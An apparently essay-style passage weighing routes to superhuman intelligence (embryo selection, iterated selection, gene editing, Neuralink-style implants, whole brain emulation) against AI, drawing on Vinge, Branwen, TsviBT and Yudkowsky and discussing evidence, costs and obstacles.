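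A week before the launch, the National Advertising Division, the American advertising industry's watchdog, recommended that Nucleus stop implying that its service can accurately tell parents which embryo will be the smartest. Nucleus said it would appeal, and Freedom Bunker found no ruling in early November. The height data from large families support the watchdog's objection, because the highest-scoring child often isn't the tallest. But selection can raise the average without finding the best embryo, just as a company can hire better staff on average with interviews that often miss the best candidate.

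Doctors' organisations are more negative about polygenic screening as a whole. Committees of the American Society for Reproductive Medicine concluded in December 2025 that clinics should not yet use it, and WYSU (2026) reported that the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics also considers the estimates unreliable. Their main worry is the lack of clinical evidence, and there is none for intelligence. Branwen dates the first birth after polygenic selection to 2020, so the oldest such child is about six. Every figure for IQ comes from simulated embryos or from adults conceived in the ordinary way.

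From these figures, I roughly estimate that a couple of European ancestry with five good embryos might expect a gain of 2 to 5 IQ points before losses. That could matter a little to a family and perhaps more to a country over several generations, but it is far too small to produce superhuman intelligence.

### Stronger methods

The simplest way to get more from selection is to repeat it. Shulman described iterated embryo selection in 2009, and his paper with Bostrom sets out four steps:

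1. Read the DNA of a set of embryos and keep those with the best scores.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until the changes add up to as much as wanted.

Ten rounds of this would take about five years, whereas ten human generations normally take at least two centuries. The children of the last round would still need two decades to grow up. Branwen thinks a programme might cost between $1 million and $100 million, so the operators would probably have to spread the cost over many children. Those children would be less closely related to the parents who raised them than children usually are. The operators would also need many donors at the start to avoid inbreeding, which would bring harmful recessive variants together.

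Chromosome selection could raise intelligence more in a single generation than embryo selection. Each parent carries two copies of every chromosome and passes on a mixture of the two. An embryo with a good version of chromosome 3 may have a poor version of chromosome 7, so the good and bad versions in an embryo mostly cancel out. Picking the better copy of every chromosome from each parent would avoid this. With the 12 per cent score from the worked example, and chromosomes passed on whole, the gain would be nearly 20 points, compared with 5.7 for the best of ten embryos and 12 for the best of a thousand. Branwen puts the possible gain with good scores at about two standard deviations. But reading the DNA of a sperm or an egg destroys it, and nobody has a practical way to assemble chosen chromosomes into a healthy human cell.

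Editing isn't limited to the gene variants the parents carry. The best-known tool, CRISPR, cuts DNA at a chosen place, and newer versions can change a single letter without cutting through both strands. For a trait like IQ, an editor would have to make hundreds of changes in one genome, which is called multiplex editing. Pigs that the company eGenesis breeds as organ donors carry 69 edits, but 59 of these disable copies of the same virus, so one set of instructions works for all 59. Hundreds of different edits would each need their own instructions, and each would add a risk of damage elsewhere in the genome.

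Editing also requires knowing which variants affect intelligence, which selection does not. Variants that lie close together on a chromosome tend to be inherited together, so a polygenic score can use a variant with no effect of its own as a marker for a neighbour that affects the brain. Choosing an embryo with the marker usually selects the neighbour too, but editing the marker alone would not change intelligence. Geneticists know the causal variant for only a small part of what the scores pick up.

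Many countries, including Britain and China, prohibit starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In the United States, a clause that Congress has attached to spending bills since 2015 stops the regulator from considering applications to do so. The only known births are three Chinese children whose embryos were edited by He Jiankui, who was sentenced to three years in prison. Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* named three start-ups that nonetheless hoped to edit embryos for pregnancy. One has since closed after its founders fell out, and one of those founders started another start-up.

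Editing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but it is the hardest proposal. The editing machinery would have to cross the blood-brain barrier, which keeps most large molecules out of the brain, then enter a large share of the brain's roughly 86 billion neurons and make many changes in each. Different neurons would end up with different subsets of the edits. The immune system might attack the machinery, particularly if the patient needed several doses. Many of the relevant variants also probably act while the brain is growing, so changing them in an adult would probably do little.

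Iterated selection and most plans for heavy editing face an unsolved problem in cell biology, which is how to give a stem cell the chemical marks that an egg or sperm needs. These epigenetic marks sit on a cell's DNA and help determine which genes are active. As eggs and sperm develop, the body erases most of the marks and writes new ones. For roughly a hundred genes, the egg and the sperm get different marks, so the child uses only the mother's copy or only the father's. Errors at these genes cause serious disorders such as Prader-Willi syndrome. A stem cell in a dish has the wrong marks for an egg or sperm, and many rounds of editing and growth can disturb them further. Biologists have completed the full cycle from stem cell to egg to healthy pup in mice, but only part of it in human cells. In 2025, a team in Oregon instead put the nuclei of skin cells into donated eggs and induced the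 eggs to discard half of their chromosomes. The eggs discarded chromosomes more or less at random, and the resulting embryos were abnormal.

*Iterated embryo selection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies making eggs and sperm from stem cells as the main technical obstacle to the method. Branwen warned that there is no cost curve to extrapolate, because this research advances through separate laboratory breakthroughs. He pointed to human cloning, which was once widely expected but, as far as anyone knows, has never happened.

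### Seven standard deviations

Benson-Tilsen co-founded the Berkeley Genomics Project, which promotes genetic engineering of this kind. He aims for people seven standard deviations above the mean, far beyond what selecting among one couple's embryos could reach, partly because he hopes they would reduce the danger from AI. Whether any genome could produce such people depends on whether the effects of variants simply add up, as all the calculations so far have assumed.

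A simplified model shows why the target isn't absurd on that assumption. Suppose that 10,000 variants affect IQ, each with a better and a worse version that are equally common and equally strong, and that together they account for half of the variance. Replacing one copy of a worse version with a better one then adds 0.15 IQ points. An average person has 10,000 better copies out of 20,000, and almost everyone is close to that number because chance differences largely cancel out across so many variants. Making 700 replacements would add seven standard deviations. But replacing all 10,000 remaining worse copies would add a hundred, for an IQ of 1,600, which is about as believable as Ashby's IQ of a million. The effects must stop adding up somewhere, but the model doesn't show where.

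Breeders have tested the assumption on other species. In 1896 researchers at the University of Illinois began selecting maize for oil. The first crop averaged under 5 per cent oil. After a hundred generations the average was around 20 per cent, far higher than in any ear of the founding crop. At the University of Alberta, researchers raised chickens of a 1957 strain and a 2005 strain on the same feed. At eight weeks the 1957 strain weighed 0.9 kilograms and the 2005 strain 4.2 kilograms. In both species, selection on ordinary small variations moved a trait well beyond the range seen at the start.

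There is a little evidence from people too. Karavani and colleagues mention a basketball player whose polygenic score for height was more than four standard deviations above the mean. He is a single case, and researchers tested him because he was extraordinarily tall, but his score suggests that many small genetic effects can still add up at extreme heights.

The chickens also show the risks of selecting for one trait. Fast-growing birds often go lame or develop heart failure, and farmers have to ration the food of those they keep for breeding. Dairy cows bred to give more milk became less fertile until breeders began to select for fertility as well. The obvious remedy is to select for several traits at once, as Branwen recommends for embryos, but this works only for problems that somebody has measured.

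Breeders also had the advantage of raising every generation to maturity, so they could see which animals were sick and breed from the others. Iterated embryo selection would go through ten generations without any of the embryos growing into adults, relying on a score calculated from data on ordinary people. That score would become less accurate with each round, as genetic reshuffling separated the markers from the variants they stand for. A more cautious programme would stop after a modest gain and wait to see how the children turned out, but it would lose most of the method's speed.

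Oil and weight are also simpler than intelligence, and a kilogram has a fixed meaning that an IQ of 205 lacks. I think the breeding record makes it likely that people more intelligent than anyone so far could be born if the epigenetic problem is solved. The record doesn't show whether they would be like a slightly more intelligent John von Neumann or much more different from us, or how healthy they would be.

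### Algernon's law

An older objection to raising intelligence through genes is that any simple change that greatly improves intelligence probably has drawbacks. If it had none, evolution would probably have made it already. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, called this Algernon's law, after Daniel Keyes's story *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse and then a man brilliant for a short time before both decline.

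Bostrom and the researcher Anders Sandberg turned the objection into a practical test in their essay "The Wisdom of Nature" (2009). They advise anyone proposing an enhancement to ask why people haven't already evolved it. If there is no good answer, the proposal probably has a hidden drawback. They describe several kinds of good answer.

Conditions may have changed since the human brain evolved. The brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, which was a serious disadvantage when food often ran out but matters little in a country where most people eat more than they need. A large head made birth dangerous before surgeons could perform Caesarean sections. Evolution may also favour different traits from the ones people want. A variant that helped its carrier prove theorems but led her to have fewer children would become rarer, even though she might be glad to have it.

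Evolution also has limits. It can't reach a better design if every step on the way is worse than the present one, and it needs many generations to respond to anything new. People have had writing for only about five thousand years, and most couldn't read until recently. Civilisation presumably began not long after humans became clever enough to start one, so there is no particular reason to think intelligence had reached its best possible level by then.

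The objection is weak for variants with tiny effects. New mutations appear in every generation, most of those that have any effect are slightly harmful, and natural selection takes a long time to remove a variant that lowers its carrier's IQ by a tenth of a point. Everyone therefore carries many slightly harmful variants that selection hasn't yet removed, so Bostrom and Sandberg's question has a simple answer when the change is to replace these with the usual version. The health data partly fit this. Branwen reports that variants associated with higher intelligence tend to go with less disease, the opposite of what a hidden drawback would produce. But some of that pattern could again come from family background, and a few conditions, such as anorexia, have shown the opposite association.

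The law is most persuasive against a single drug or gene that is supposed to produce a large improvement in everyone, since evolution has had many chances to make one big, simple change. It is weak against ordinary embryo selection, because the parents could have produced the same combination of variants by chance, and clever children with such combinations are born every day without obvious harm. A genome seven standard deviations above average would occur in about one person in a trillion. Only about a hundred billion people have ever lived, so natural selection has almost certainly never acted on such a genome. Its absence is therefore no evidence that it would be harmful, but there is also nobody whose health could show that it would be safe.

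## Brain implants and brain emulation

Implants and emulation would both start from a brain that has already developed, so neither would require waiting for a child to grow up. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or both. Dozens of paralysed people already control computers through implants. No one has yet produced a faithful software copy of any animal's brain, even that of a worm with about 300 neurons.

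### How electrodes read and write

A neuron signals by firing a spike, a change in voltage that lasts about a thousandth of a second. A nearby electrode can pick up the spike. The best-known implant, the N1 from Elon Musk's company Neuralink, has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, each thinner than a hair, according to Financial Express' *Neuralink unveils 'Telepathy', 'Blindsight'*. A surgical robot inserts the threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Chips in the implant amplify the signals and send them wirelessly to a computer.

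The spikes then have to be translated into intended movements. Engineers ask the user to try to move a hand in a certain direction, record which neurons fire, and fit a program called a decoder that infers the intended movement from the firing. This is possible because a paralysed person's motor cortex still produces movement signals, even though they no longer reach the muscles.

Speech decoding uses the same principle. Ta Nea's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) describes how Neuralink calibrated the implant of Kenneth Shock, who has ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He first said sentences aloud, then mouthed them, and finally only imagined saying them. The decoder turns signals meant for his mouth, tongue and vocal cords into phonemes, the sounds that make up words. It then assembles these into words,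 which a computer speaks in a synthetic version of his voice.

Decoders go out of date because electrodes shift and the neurons' activity changes. Neuralink's users used to spend about 55 minutes a week recalibrating. The company has since trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, which cut recalibration to about ten minutes a week for some users, according to Chip.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026).

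An electrode writes to the brain by delivering a small pulse of current that makes nearby neurons fire. Neuralink's Blindsight device is meant to turn a camera's picture into pulses in the visual cortex, so that a blind person sees points of light. The company expects what users see with the first version to look like a coarse grid of pixels. Writing a precise signal is much harder than reading one because a pulse excites whichever neurons are near the electrode, even if they have different functions.

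### What implants can do now

Neuralink had 12 users in September 2025 and 21 trial participants by January 2026, according to Reuters. In November 2026 the company put the total at more than 30 and announced that the FDA, the American regulator, had allowed it to begin a pivotal trial in people with ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). Companies use pivotal trials to apply for permission to sell a device. Neuralink had not announced the trial's size or length, according to Silverman in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*.

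Engineers usually measure cursor control in bits per second. A correct choice between two equally likely targets conveys one bit, and each doubling of the number of targets adds another, so a correct choice among 1,024 conveys ten. Wrong choices lower the score. In 2017 three users in a Stanford University study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. Neuralink's record is now 11.32, or slightly more than one correct choice among 1,024 targets every second. Able-bodied people average 8 to 10 with a mouse, according to company figures in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Chip.pl cautions that laboratories use different tasks and scoring methods, and that the record comes from Neuralink's own technical publication.

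Neuralink's users have typed up to 40 words a minute by assigning letters to ten imagined fingers. The company now claims 75 words a minute for decoded speech, though nobody has independently certified this, according to El Español's *La telepatía de Elon Musk coge forma* (2026). In ordinary conversation, people speak at about 140 words a minute.

University teams reached similar speeds earlier. In 2023, a group at Stanford decoded attempted speech at 62 words a minute but got about a quarter of the words wrong, and a group in San Francisco reached 78 with a similar error rate. In 2024, researchers at the University of California, Davis, used 256 electrodes to get about 97 per cent of words right, at roughly 32 words a minute. Speed and accuracy trade off, so Neuralink's 75 words a minute is hard to judge without an error rate.

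Neuralink's rivals have made different compromises. Synchron's device has only 16 electrodes and transmits about one bit per second, according to Live in the Future, but surgeons can thread it through a blood vessel without opening the skull. Paradromics uses more than 1,600 electrodes, and its *Think Fast* claims more than 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company designed. Live in the Future's comparison lists that result as preclinical, with no human patients, so it measures how much information the electrodes can pick up from a brain, not how quickly a person could use them to communicate. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, announced in January 2026 that it would try to replace electrodes with molecules and ultrasound, which might reach many neurons with less damage.

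All of these devices are meant to restore lost functions. Speaking at 75 words a minute would greatly help someone who can't speak, but most people already speak faster than that. Neuralink plans to explore voluntary implants for enhancement once the technology has proved safe, according to Contrary Research. Future versions of Blindsight might show infrared, for example, but a sighted person can already see infrared images on a screen without surgery. To make a healthy person more intelligent, an implant would have to do something that a screen and keyboard can't.

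### Whether bandwidth is the bottleneck

Musk wants a brain implant to speed up communication between people and machines. In October 2026 he wrote that the implant's output would "vastly exceed the fastest human speech or typing in a few years". On this view, the brain is a fast computer with slow connections, and faster connections would let it work with machines as an equal.

In 1993, Vinge thought that a simple link of this kind, carrying 100 bits per second, would be very useful to stroke victims. He also thought that, because people are so good at learning, surgeons might not have to choose its target neurons precisely. He wrote that a connection to the optic nerve could carry about a million bits per second, but that engineers would need to understand the fine structure of the visual system and place a huge web of electrodes with great precision. Adding a new high-speed path alongside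 the brain's existing ones would be much harder. Neuralink's cursor record, 33 years later, is about a ninth of his figure for the simple link.

A faster connection might also not help much, because the optic nerve already gives anyone with working eyes about the capacity that Vinge described. A student can see a page of physics in a fraction of a second and still need an hour to understand it, and a faster connection would not shorten that hour.

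The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whether people are typing, moving or memorising. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, explains that the estimate counts only differences that affect the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist hits, but not how hard. A fast typist produces about 120 words a minute, or 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character conveys only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. By the same calculation, Neuralink's 75 words a minute comes to about 6 bits per second and ordinary conversation to about 12. Live in the Future puts speech at 40, and such figures depend on how predictable the words are assumed to be to the listener. All of these figures are thousands of times lower than Vinge's million.

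Jiang argues that people act slowly by this measure because they choose goals slowly and leave the details to the body. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn only a few times a second. Each turn requires many muscles to work together precisely, but practised routines and feedback from the fingers handle that. More electrodes could read the decision sooner and with fewer errors, but they wouldn't speed up the next decision.

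A decoder that read thoughts before they became actions would also pick up words that the user considered and rejected, or was only reading silently. The user would have to confirm what she meant to say, which takes time. Zheng and Meister suggested, half in jest, that an implant with a huge number of channels might be about as fast as a phone call.

Their estimate comes entirely from people acting through ordinary bodies, so it can't rule out that people think faster than their bodies can express. Jiang accepts that this is an open question. Paradromics also points out that coordinating the body's joints takes about 465 bits per second, so someone controlling a robotic body could use much more than 10. This is a good reason to build faster implants for paralysed people, but better control of an arm wouldn't help anyone with intellectual work such as proving a theorem.

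Neuralink's results suggest that the number of working electrodes isn't the main limit on speed, at least for cursor control. After some threads in its first patient, Noland Arbaugh, pulled out of place, only about 15 per cent of his electrodes were active. He still reached 9.51 bits per second, according to ElonX's *How does Neuralink measure the performance of its interface?*. The company says its later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants, yet the record has risen by only 19 per cent. If speed depended mainly on the number of working electrodes, the record should have risen several-fold, although the comparison is rough because the users and decoders differ.

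A slow connection can also direct a great deal of work, as in Ashby's example of the secretary and the plumber. Neuralink is testing a feature that lets users call up Grok, Musk's AI model, by thinking "Hey Neuralink". The user supplies a few bits and Grok works out the response. That could be very useful to someone who can't move, but by the removal criterion most of the added ability is AI, and anyone with a keyboard can get the same help.

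### Connecting brains to brains

TsviBT objects that nobody understands thinking well enough to write code that would improve it. This objection would apply even if bandwidth were unlimited. A chip that receives two numbers from the brain and returns their sum would be fairly simple to design. But nobody can specify which signals a chip should receive from a mathematician looking for a gap in a proof, or what it should send back to help her find it.

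Nobody would need to specify this if an AI system could learn it by trial and error, as decoders do. Decoders can learn from thousands of attempts to reach a target, with a clear result each time. But a mathematician may take weeks to find out whether an idea was any good, which gives an AI system very little to learn from. A system that did learn to supply good ideas might also be able to use them without her. The objection is therefore strong for the creative thinking that TsviBT wants to improve, and weaker for tasks with quick, measurable results.

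His alternative is to connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, since neurons organise themselves usefully when connected. Electrodes would read signals in one place, send them through a wire or by radio, and write them somewhere else. The two places could be distant areas of one brain, two people's brains, or a brain and neurons grown in a laboratory.

In support of adding connections within one brain, he points out that white matter, the brain's long-distance wiring, makes up about half of the human brain but only about a tenth of a rodent's. White matter uses a lot of space and energy, so having more of it presumably gave our ancestors an advantage. Artificial wires could be faster and take up less room. He estimates that a major improvement in problem-solving would take more than a million connections, whereas current implants provide fewer than ten thousand.

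The anatomical argument is suggestive at best. Large mammals generally have a higher proportion of white matter than small ones because their wiring has further to go, so the human proportion may mostly reflect the size of our brains. Surgery provides some evidence against the idea. Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, a bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and patients' IQ scores usually changed little. IQ tests may miss what these patients lost, and their brains were already unusual. Still, if losing 200 million connections changes IQ so little, it's hard to be confident that gaining one million would raise it much.

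TsviBT thinks linking two people's brains might need about a hundredth as many connections, which would put it almost within reach of present implants. The link could be faster than speech and might convey things that people can't put into words, but he doubts it would make the pair much better at philosophical problems. The Canadian twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan are a natural case that resembles such a link. They were born joined at the head, with a bridge of tissue between their brains, and reportedly share some of what they see and feel. They have remained two people with separate personalities, and there are no reports that the connection has made them exceptionally intelligent.

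All of these proposals use electrodes, which damage the brain. TsviBT writes that current electrodes kill more neurons than they record, and he calls the ratio of neurons killed to neurons recorded the butcher number. If each electrode killed ten neurons, a million electrodes would kill ten million. This is only about 0.01 per cent of the neurons in a human brain, but the losses would be concentrated in the areas the surgeon was trying to improve. Bleeding and scarring would add to the damage. Electrodes also can't reproduce the signals that pass backwards across a synapse, the junction between two neurons, and the brain may need these signals to learn.

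### How emulation would work

In *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008), Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom divided the project into scanning a brain, translating the scan into a model, and running the model on a computer. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) reviewed progress since then in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and adopted the roadmap's distinction between simulation and emulation. A simulation reproduces the original's outputs by any means, whereas an emulation produces them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail.

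A language model trained on someone's diary illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation. The model would be a simulation, since it could imitate her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would probably invent one. An emulation of her brain would recall the actual memory, or report that it couldn't.

Ideally, researchers would first record which neurons fire, and when, while the animal is alive. After its death, they would preserve the brain chemically and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, several thousand times thinner than a sheet of paper. An electron microscope would photograph every slice. AI programs would align the images and trace each neuron from one slice to the next, and people would correct the mistakes. The result would be a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses between them.

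| Animal | Neurons | Synapses | Progress of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 | About 5,000 | Complete |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | About 50 million | Complete for adult brains of both sexes |
| Mouse | About 70 million | Perhaps 260 billion | One cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain |
| Human | About 86 billion | 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion | About one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% |

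The human totals are textbook figures from *Does a label survive the loop?* (2026). The mouse total is extrapolated from the mapped piece of cortex, which contains 523 million synapses, on the assumption that the whole brain is equally dense with them. Even the mapped pieces are unfinished, and people have fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample.

Mapping has become much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, compared with about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would still cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more complex than those of a zebrafish, so the real cost at today's prices would probably be higher. The images of one human brain would take up at least two zettabytes before compression, enough to fill two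 billion one-terabyte drives.

Next, researchers need a model of each neuron. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which represents a neuron by a single voltage V:

τ × dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R × I

Here I is the current arriving from other neurons and R is the cell's electrical resistance. V₀ is the resting voltage, and τ determines how quickly V returns to it. When V reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires, sends a signal through its synapses and resets. More detailed models divide the neuron into compartments and track the channels that let charged particles through its membrane. These models may be more accurate, but they need many more measurements.

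The roadmap estimated that running a human brain would take about 10^18 operations per second with simple spiking neurons, 10^22 with detailed electrical models, and 10^25 if the chemistry inside the cells also mattered. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a mouse neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million operations per second and 15 to 30 kilobytes of memory. If human neurons need about the same, a human brain would take less than 10^18 operations per second and 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes of memory. Roughly 4,500 to 9,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips have that much memory, and the largest AI data centres have many more chips than that. Getting the chips to exchange signals quickly enough would also be a serious problem. But if simple neuron models are good enough, the missing data is a bigger obstacle than the hardware.

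The last step is to check the model against the animal. Researchers can test whether it predicts brain activity that they didn't use to build it, or connect it to a simulated body and watch what it does. A more demanding test is to silence the same neuron in the animal and in the model, then compare the effects. A program can predict activity without any knowledge of the wiring, so prediction alone isn't enough. Neural networks trained only on recordings from 284 worms could predict the worms' brain activity for up to about 20 seconds. These networks are simulations under the roadmap's definition.

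### Why a wiring map isn't enough

Biologists published the neural wiring of the roundworm C. elegans in 1986, but forty years later nobody can use it to reproduce everything the worm does. OpenWorm, a volunteer project that began in 2011, built a simulated worm that can crawl but can't yet learn or find its way to food. In 2024, a more integrated model called BAAIWorm reproduced the zigzag path that real worms take.

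A circuit of two neurons shows why wiring alone doesn't determine behavior. Suppose a light-sensing neuron connects to a neuron that makes the animal swim forward. When the light comes on, the animal swims if the synapse excites the second neuron and stops if the synapse inhibits it. A map that records only the connection is the same in both cases. Researchers can often infer from other evidence whether a synapse excites or inhibits, but they also need to know how strong it is, how easily each neuron fires and how all of this changes with experience. An electron microscope reveals little about the molecules that determine these properties.

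Neurons also influence each other without synapses. The worm has more than 300 neuropeptides, small signalling molecules that can drift to distant cells and act for seconds to hours. In one experiment, researchers used light to activate the worm's neurons one at a time and measured the response in others, covering 23,433 pairs. Signals often travelled differently from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these molecules.

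Recording the activity directly would fill some of the gaps, but it's harder than mapping because researchers have to record from a living brain without harming it, whereas they can image a dead one under a microscope for years. The most complete simultaneous recordings so far cover about 80 per cent of a young zebrafish's brain and half of the worm's neurons, and most are too slow to catch individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to learn how structure determines function in small animals, then apply the rules to mammals. This would work only if the rules carry over, which nobody has shown.

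The fruit fly provides the best evidence that wiring can reveal a lot about how a brain works. In 2024, Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the report, and his colleagues modeled the fly's whole brain from its connectome and the predicted type of each synapse. The model used simple integrate-and-fire neurons, yet it correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming.

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a brain emulation company, released a video of a simulated fly body that walked, groomed and fed under the control of a brain model based on the connectome. Some people called it an uploaded fly. How impressive it is depends on how much of the behaviour came from the brain model. Virtual fly bodies often come with ready-made controllers that turn a simple command to walk into coordinated movements of six legs. If the brain model only chooses between such commands, a fairly crude model could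 produce a lifelike video. The demonstration is still an advance on a brain model with no body, but it doesn't show that the model would learn, tire or change its mind as a particular fly would. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no model of any animal scored highly on all ten of the features they rated.

A human emulation would have to get much more right, because people would want it to remember and reason as well as move. TsviBT points out that researchers know something about what happens in a neuron within a second, but very little about processes that take longer than about five seconds. He thinks these slower processes are essential to thinking. An emulation without them might respond sensibly for a moment but be unable to follow an argument.

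### What running as software would add

A faithful emulation would at first be no more intelligent than the person scanned. Its advantages would come from speed, copying and editing.

An emulation that ran a thousand times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Vinge called a mind like a human's but faster "weakly superhuman", and one that is better in kind "strongly superhuman". He doubted that speed alone could turn the first into the second, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's thoughts would ever add up to a human insight. The comparison slightly understates what a fast human could do, because she could read, write and build on her earlier work, which a dog can't. A physicist with a thousand years to think might well achieve things that no physicist has managed in fifty, though she would still have to wait for experiments. Vinge also expected that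 a mind running a million times faster than ours would burn out within a few weeks of outside time.

Copying would let an organisation train one excellent engineer and then run ten thousand copies of her. They would share her knowledge and blind spots, so they would probably be better at dividing up a large job than at finding an idea she would never have had. They could learn different things afterwards, but nobody knows how to merge what they had learned into one mind.

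Editing an emulation might eventually produce a qualitatively better mind. Researchers could change one part, run the edited emulation beside an unedited copy on the same problem, and restore the original if the change did harm. Genetic engineers have to wait decades to see the result of a change and can't undo it. TsviBT's objection to brain-computer interfaces still applies, because researchers would need to know what to change, but it is weaker here because they could see every part of the working mind and try many changes quickly. Some changes might alter what the person cares about, which a test of problem-solving wouldn't detect.

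Emulation belongs to both routes. An emulation's knowledge, habits and values would come from a human life, as in IA, but it would run on a machine that needs no living person, as in AI. Many general claims about IA or AI therefore would not apply to it. It would not have to fit inside a skull or spend twenty years growing up, which are the usual reasons for thinking that IA must be slow. It also would not start with goals that engineers had to specify, which is a common worry about AI.

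A program that reproduced a person's ability to solve problems but not her memories or loyalties would be an AI with an unusual design. Researchers who understood the brain well enough to build it might also speed up AI in general. Even a perfect copy might not amplify the intelligence of the person who volunteered. Present scanning methods destroy the brain, so she would have to believe that the copy would be her to see the process as amplifying her own intelligence. If she didn't, she would be giving her brain, after her death, to create a different person more intelligent than she ever was.

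## Which route gets there first

Vinge thought IA was very likely "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than AI. But an easier route can still take longer if few people work on it or if each step takes decades.

### The argument for the easier road

Vinge gave his reasons in two sentences. Spelled out, they make this argument:

1. Human beings already contain solutions to the hardest problems in making a mind.
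2. Building on a working solution is easier than building from nothing.
3. To make a machine mind, engineers would first have to find out what human minds really are, and then build machines that are all of that.
4. So it is easier to amplify humans than to build superhuman machines.

Evolution has produced minds that can learn languages, make plans and prove theorems, and there is some reason to think that small changes to such a mind can make a big difference. In his chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Yudkowsky noted that our ancestors' intelligence became much more effective quite suddenly, even though natural selection on their genes was roughly steady. But evolution did this by growing slightly different brains over several million years and discarding the failures, not by upgrading adults. The precedent therefore supports genetic methods better than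 the networks and interfaces Vinge had in mind.

Yudkowsky doubted that building on the brain would be easier, and in a draft of the chapter's ending he predicted that it would be easier to build a 747 from scratch than to scale up a bird or attach jet engines to one. A bird flies very well, but its parts only work together at about their present size. If every dimension doubles, the bird weighs eight times as much but has only four times the wing area, so each square metre of wing has to hold up twice the weight. A bird with jet engines would need fuel tanks and a skeleton that could take the thrust. Breeders have already scaled up one bird, the chicken. The Alberta chickens of 2005 weighed more than four times as much as those of 1957, and chickens of that kind can barely fly.

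Nobody designed the brain for upgrades either. It has to fit inside a skull, run on about 20 watts and grow from a single cell, and its parts adapted to each other over millions of years. But the comparison with a bird only illustrates the difficulty, and other comparisons support Vinge. Drug companies have made human insulin since the 1980s by putting a human gene into bacteria, but nobody has yet built a living cell from scratch. Modifying the bacterium was easier because biologists knew exactly where to make the change and what it would do.

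Some ways of amplifying intelligence don't require understanding how the brain thinks. Workstations were an easy form of IA because people could use them through their eyes and fingers. Embryo selection doesn't require a theory of thinking either, because a polygenic score only records which variants go with better test results. An implant meant to improve reasoning is harder to build because nobody knows which signals it should send. Vinge's claim that building on a working solution is easier therefore holds for tools and, to some extent, for embryo selection. But tools leave the person's own thinking much as it was, and embryo selection takes a generation.

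### Training without a theory of thought

Vinge's third step has fared worst. Engineers have built very capable machines without finding out what human minds really are.

A language model starts with the text so far and gives a probability to each possible next word. It calculates these probabilities using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Before training, the parameters are random and the predictions are useless. The training program shows the model a passage, looks at the probability p that it gave to the word that really came next, and computes an error:

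L = −log p

If the model gave the correct word a probability of 0.5, the error is about 0.7. If it gave it 0.01, the error is 4.6. The program then uses calculus to find how the error would change if each parameter were slightly larger, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

new θ = θ − η × ∂L/∂θ

Here θ is one parameter and η sets the step size. This procedure is called gradient descent. After training on trillions of words, the model predicts text well, which takes grammar, facts and some reasoning. Developers usually then give the model problems with checkable answers, such as programming tasks, and adjust the parameters to make successful attempts more likely.

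The engineers choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error, but they don't have to write down how to find a gap in a proof. This is close to Ashby's plan for a machine that searches for solutions. Gradient descent avoids the impossibly long search that worried him because it calculates a useful direction in which to change every parameter at once, instead of trying combinations at random.

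Yudkowsky anticipated part of this. He wrote in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book that decades of tweaking had made neural networks more powerful, although their users had no idea how the networks made decisions. He also argued that more computing power reduces the amount of theory needed to develop AI, which he considered a danger. Even Vinge imagined that the decisive moment might surprise the researchers, who would protest that they were "just tweaking some parameters". That is hard to reconcile with his claim that researchers would first have to understand the human mind.

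Part of his argument still applies in a different form. Language models learned mostly from text that people had written, so their makers built on solutions humans had already found, without altering human brains. If building on existing solutions is easier, AI now has that advantage too.

### How each route feeds on itself

*Singularity*, a mailing-list post by Yudkowsky (1998), described intelligence enhancement as a two-stage cycle in which people improve the technology and the technology improves people, who then improve the technology again. He expected the surgical methods he had considered to need years of preparation and to work best if begun in infancy. An AI system that could do AI research would need only one stage.

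Each full cycle of a genetic method takes about 25 years. Iterated embryo selection could fit several generations of embryos into a few years, but the children born at the end would still have to grow up and train before doing any research. Yudkowsky cited a finding that outstanding work in fields from music to mathematics takes at least ten years of effort. If a programme's first children were born in 2035, they would probably contribute little before the late 2050s.

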